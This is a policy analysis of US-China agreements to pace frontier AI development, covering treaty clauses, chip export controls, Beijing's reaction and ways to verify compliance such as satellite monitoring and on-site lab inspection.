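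The title gives the main finding. If governments behave like the players, a rival may become more reckless when the leader pulls further ahead, and more careful, though not necessarily slower, when the leader slows down. The comparison with governments is loose, because the stakes were small and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A laboratory that lost control of its AI would also endanger its rivals, including those that had paused.

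## Clauses that bring outsiders in or release the signatories

An agreement's drafters can delay the signatories' duties until certain states have joined, loosen them if an outsider speeds up its AI development, end them on a fixed date, or penalise countries that stay out. All of these clauses work better when signatories can see what is happening in foreign laboratories.

### Conditions for starting

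A treaty can specify which states must ratify it before it takes effect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, required ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. It took effect that October without China or France. China exploded its first bomb a year later and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The founding members could tolerate this because China was far behind. In AI, China is the closest competitor, so a pacing treaty that could take effect without it would give the signatories no protection.

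The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect once it had at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. It didn't require particular countries to join. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold for computing power. But if American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, they hold 94% of the two countries' total, and a treaty with a two-thirds threshold could take effect without China. To prevent that, the drafters would have to name China as a required member.

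If a treaty takes effect only once China ratifies it, Beijing has a veto and can demand concessions in return for ratifying. Until it ratifies, nobody slows down and the danger continues. A treaty could avoid part of this problem by starting the less burdensome duties, such as testing and incident reporting, immediately and delaying only the limits on the pace of development until China ratifies.

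Writers disagree about whether even slowing AI development should wait for an agreement. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) says that if the United States considers slowing down, it must also seriously pursue reciprocal restraint from China. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate without an agreement, because slowing down would shrink its lead less than most people assume.

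### Duties that loosen

The AI Futures Project suggests making its monthly risk limit adjustable. The government would first set the limit at a level the United States could achieve alone, assuming that China doesn't regulate adequately. The United States could then tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules, or relax it if China accelerated.

This protects the signatories better than a fixed duty, but it can't recover ground they have lost. Suppose American laboratories work at 80% of their normal pace and Chinese laboratories speed up from 100% to 150%. The American lead then shrinks by 0.7 months every month. If Washington needs three months to confirm the speedup, the lead shrinks by 2.1 months before the limit changes. Even after the Americans return to full speed, it keeps shrinking by half a month each month.

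The clause also needs to define acceleration. Qian found that the implicit American answer to how large a lead is enough seems to be "the larger, the better". An official who thinks that way could treat any Chinese progress as a reason to relax the limit. If China had a matching clause, it would then relax its own limit, and one mistaken intelligence report could end the restraint on both sides. Requiring an independent body to confirm the acceleration would make such mistakes less likely, though it would take time.

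The withdrawal clause in the Partial Test Ban Treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Under a complete pause on AI development, a country that discovered cheating and gave such notice could lose another three months waiting. An AI treaty could let members suspend their duties immediately after a proven breach and still require notice from members leaving for any other reason.

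### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long signatories can lose ground and makes signing easier for a government that doubts the agreement will work. But signatories can store chips and plan training runs before that date, so they may resume development faster than they stopped it.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, has an end date. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) asks whether an agreement like this could last until its end date, and concludes that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

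The time a secret project needs to gain a decisive lead can shrink during a pause if the two countries keep adding chips. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the project would need 16 months with the chips available in 2035, and that computing power then doubles every year. By 2040 the same work would take half a month. Inspecting each laboratory every three months would be adequate in 2035, but by 2040 a project could start and finish between inspections. A long pause therefore needs either a limit on new chips or inspections that become more frequent each year.

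### Penalties for staying out

The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. From 1990 its members could not import the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-members. A country that stayed out to sell the chemicals or keep using them therefore lost most of its customers or suppliers. Members could exempt a non-member that followed the rules, so the penalty was for free-riding rather than for failing to sign.

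The protocol also offered benefits. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help them pay for compliance. China joined in 1991, and every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009.

An AI agreement could copy this by denying advanced chips to outsiders and refusing to buy their AI services. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, so the export ban would hurt outsiders. An import ban would work less well, because customs officers can't stop people from downloading publicly available model weights the way they can stop refrigerators containing banned chemicals.

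The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is even weaker when the outsider is China. A country outside the Protocol could at best gain a modest market in old chemicals, for which industry was already developing substitutes, whereas one outside an AI pacing agreement might gain the world's strongest AI, which could be worth losing years of trade for. China also has a large domestic market and can retaliate.

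A country that joined the Montreal Protocol escaped its trade ban. By contrast, the United States already restricts chip sales to China for reasons unrelated to any safety agreement, and it hasn't promised to lift the restrictions if China signs one. If they would stay in place anyway, they give China no reason to sign.

### Throttling in return for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, published by the law and national security website Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using such pressure as leverage. They argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress. Under the deal, the United States would hold back from throttling, and in return China would limit its own pace.

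Without a threat from Washington, China might refuse to slow down. Suppose it is seven months behind the United States, and an agreement would slow both countries by the same proportion. Signing would make a temporary American lead permanent, so China would do better to refuse and hope to catch up. Now suppose Washington can credibly threaten to cut off enough chips and copying to leave China 13 months behind if it refuses. Staying seven months behind becomes the better choice if Beijing cares about the size of the gap. If it cares only about being first, the threat changes little, because China is second either way.

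An agreement could address permanence directly by setting a common ceiling on ability for the United States and China instead of a common speed. China would be allowed to reach that ceiling, and under a long pause the two countries would then be equal until an agreed restart. The United States would deliberately give up its lead in exchange for a limit on what either side could build.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a smaller concession. In one scenario, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and has built a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues, and the two countries agree to inspections, mostly of the United States by China. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the economic gains. The money wouldn't directly shorten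 the American lead in models, and the older models would help Chinese laboratories somewhat, but less than new ones would.

Chinese retaliation could undermine the threat of throttling. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan of Brookings warns that Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, metals that weapons makers and other manufacturers need. He adds that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. If throttling slowed data centre construction in the United States as well as AI training in China, Beijing would know that Washington might not keep it up for long.

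The American promise could also be hard to keep. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee advanced in January 2026, would give Congress 30 days to review and possibly block licences to sell advanced AI chips to adversaries. It would also require the government to refuse licences for chips stronger than Nvidia's H200, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). If a bill like this became law, a president could offer Beijing better chips and Congress could then block the sale.

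China can also take back its concession more easily than the United States can. A Chinese laboratory can resume full speed the day after it receives a shipment of chips, but the United States can't recover the chips. Sending the chips in small shipments, each after a period of confirmed compliance, would reduce this risk. So would renting computing power to China instead, because the supplier can switch it off.

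### What chips are worth

Export controls can also offset a slowdown without any deal. If they slow China as much as pacing slows the United States, the lead stays the same. In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander used Institute for Progress estimates of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and about twice as much if advanced chips were sold openly.

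The table converts these ratios into time at Alexander's exchange rate.

| Change in policy | American advantage in computing power | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting duties | 10 times falls to 9.8 | 3 to 6 days shorter |
| Selling advanced chips to China | 10 times falls to 2 | 8 to 17 months shorter |
| Ending chip smuggling | 10 times rises to 31 | 6 to 12 months longer |

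By this measure, selling the chips gives up about 80 times as much ground as the testing duties do. The estimates in months are rough, because the chip ratios count only what each country adds in one year, while a laboratory trains on everything it has accumulated. The full effect would take several years to appear, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the ground lost to testing.

Lead time lost to pacing is harder to offset. At the lower rate implied by the Institute for Progress's figures, ending smuggling would eventually add about five months to the lead, while Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would remove about seven. The cap would also take effect much sooner.

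Alexander wrote before Washington relaxed its rules. In December 2025 the Trump administration dropped its policy of normally refusing to license H200 sales to China. According to Esposito and Sergi, the Commerce Department moved to case-by-case review in January and required testing in the United States before export, a limit of half the volume of domestic sales, and a 25% tariff. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Trump appeared to have received nothing from China in return, so he had given away a concession that might have secured some restraint.

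The advantage didn't fall to two, partly because Beijing wanted the chips less than its companies did. It reportedly planned to approve purchases only in exceptional cases, and in September NDTV reported that China had avoided the H200 to develop its own industry. The ratio of 16 that 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk use in late 2026 is higher than Alexander's ten, but it measures the computing power laboratories can use rather than what each country adds in a year.

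Washington tightened its controls in mid-November, after a scandal over Nvidia's sales to companies suspected of passing chips to China. It issued a rule on overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says the rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that an index of Chinese technology shares listed in Hong Kong fell 13% in two weeks. Alibaba, which had rented computing power from a Singapore company at the centre of the scandal, led the fall.

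Investors evidently expect the rule to hurt, but it is too early to measure its effect on Chinese models. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that the new controls on chips and distillation were visibly slowing Chinese progress within weeks. The column also defends the earlier policy of allowing access abroad, arguing that it drew Chinese business away from domestic chipmakers and may have let the United States see what went in and out of the data centres. Closing that access may therefore slow China now but strengthen its chip industry later.

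Controls on the machines that make chips could prevent that. A think-tank report discussed in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* projects that if all exports of chipmaking tools stopped now, China could be making roughly one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. That would be a very large offset, but it would come too late for a slowdown that begins in 2027.

The United States can't both withhold chips from China to offset its own slowdown and offer the same chips as a concession. If it keeps the export controls, slowing down alone is less risky, but it has less to offer Beijing. If it sells the chips in return for a promise to limit the pace of AI development, and the promise fails, it will face a stronger competitor with less time to respond. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China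 and enforcing the controls strictly, and predicts a middle path. That path might achieve neither aim well, since partial controls leave China room to catch up and still give it a reason to distrust American safety proposals.

### Beijing's response

That distrust was plain in the reaction to Amodei's September essay. Beijing's response included the charge of a "Cold War playbook". The state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

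Chinese experts quoted by Global Times made a similar case, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). They argued that Amodei's call to slow down and Washington's refusal were both meant to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." State media chose these experts, so their remarks show the official line better than the range of Chinese opinion. But American critics make the same complaint about China, that the other side will use the agreement to get ahead.

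Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts an exchange with a Chinese counterpart. Reminded that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Americans tend to cite Cold War arms control as a success that both sides shared, but a Chinese official may remember that the Soviet Union collapsed.

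Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, and she says open release has become a geopolitical position for Beijing. China also now argues that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice. If a deal required China to close its models or give up distillation, China would therefore be conceding much more than a slower pace.

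A threat to throttle could create the race it is meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China, at least in public, isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. But it may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying a race is already under way. If that is right, Washington would do better to offer the deal before making the threat.

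Others think self-interest could be enough. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, likewise says a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. Both arguments concern mutual restraint, and neither gives a government a reason to slow down if it suspects the other has secretly continued.

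### Amodei's four levels

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China at four levels of difficulty, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. This is a reasonable order in which to negotiate them, but it doesn't show how much ground a signatory would lose under each, because that depends on whether both sides comply.

| Agreement with China | Change in the American lead if both comply | If China secretly breaks it |
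|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-assisted biological weapons | Almost none | Almost none, though many people could die |
| Exchange of incident warnings | Almost none | Almost none |
| Same proportional slowdown for both | Almost none | Shrinks for as long as the breach lasts |
| Full pause | None if both stop and restart at the same time | Shrinks by up to a month every month |

The two middle rows are agreements discussed earlier, not Amodei's own middle levels. The table shows that a full pause, the hardest agreement to negotiate, can lead to some of the smallest losses of ground if both countries keep it. It leads to the largest loss only when one of them cheats. Cheating on a bioweapons ban could be catastrophic, but it would barely affect who has the best models, so fear of losing the lead is no reason to refuse the ban.

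Easier agreements don't necessarily lead to harder ones. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls this sensible but doubts that it is a template, because safety agreements would probably constrain China's development of AI. It also notes that American and Soviet talks produced nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis. The two countries signed the test ban and a hotline agreement nine months after the crisis, but Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience.

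### When nobody can see compliance

Suppose the United States and China have both paused, with the United States nine months ahead. If a Chinese laboratory secretly resumes at its normal speed, the lead shrinks by a month every month until someone notices. The Americans are still six months ahead if they notice after three months, but if they haven't noticed after a year, they are three months behind and may still believe they are ahead.

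An agreement can also collapse when no signatory wants to break it. If China can't prove that it has stopped, the United States may secretly continue as a precaution, and China may do so for the same reason.

The negotiators of the 1963 treaty avoided this by banning only what they could detect from a distance. Atmospheric explosions release radioactive debris that aircraft and ground stations can collect far away. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the treaty left those tests legal. It reduced fallout but didn't stop the arms race, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

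An AI treaty on the same principle could cover the construction of very large data centres, which satellites can detect, and the public release of models. It would not cover research inside laboratories, which is where a lead in AI comes from. Like the test ban, it might move the most important work to places outsiders can't observe.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose putting inspectors inside the laboratories instead. Many sceptics say that a slowdown must wait for devices that can check what a chip is doing without revealing secrets, and that a determined government could still fool them. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, answer that people can do the job now. They call this whole-lab inspection, and it would work as follows:

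- American and Chinese inspectors could enter each other's frontier laboratories and data centres and question staff.
- They could read internal messages, work records, code and data on computer use, but couldn't change anything.
- They would examine the jobs using the most computing power and have AI agents search the records for possible violations.
- To find hidden projects, they would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power each country declared, then check satellite images and electricity use.

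Inspectors with this access could check detailed rules, such as a ban on AI doing research without human supervision, but each country would see almost all of the other's methods. Choussat and Khoja think this changes little, because staff already move between companies and foreign spies can steal most of what they want. That is plausible for general ideas but less so for details. American companies redact even what they show to evaluators they have chosen themselves.

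The leak would matter least during the pause, when nobody could use the secrets to train a stronger model. Once the pause ended, Chinese laboratories would restart with American methods, and the American lead would rest mainly on chips. In the earlier formula, whole-lab inspection keeps a secret breach from shortening the lead, but it may add several months to K. Inspection is therefore worthwhile for a pause of several years, during which undetected cheating could erase the lead and put the cheater well ahead, but not for a pause of a few weeks.

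Choussat and Khoja say that if either country refused inspectors, the other could still slow it down through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. These methods might work, but they could start the conflict that an agreement is supposed to prevent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt superintelligence development, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that relies more on controlling chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs. Members would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. The draft also bans research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide. The training limit is easier to enforce than the research ban because chips are easier to count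 than ideas. The research ban matters because a better algorithm could let a cheater achieve the same result with fewer chips than inspectors are looking for.

All three approaches work better if the leader has time to respond after discovering a breach, which complicates any deal that China would accept. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that a rival at the same level of ability leaves less time to answer a secret advance. A common ceiling would satisfy Beijing's demand not to be second forever, but it would remove the months in which Washington could respond to cheating. Inspectors would have to work faster as the deal narrowed the gap between the two countries.
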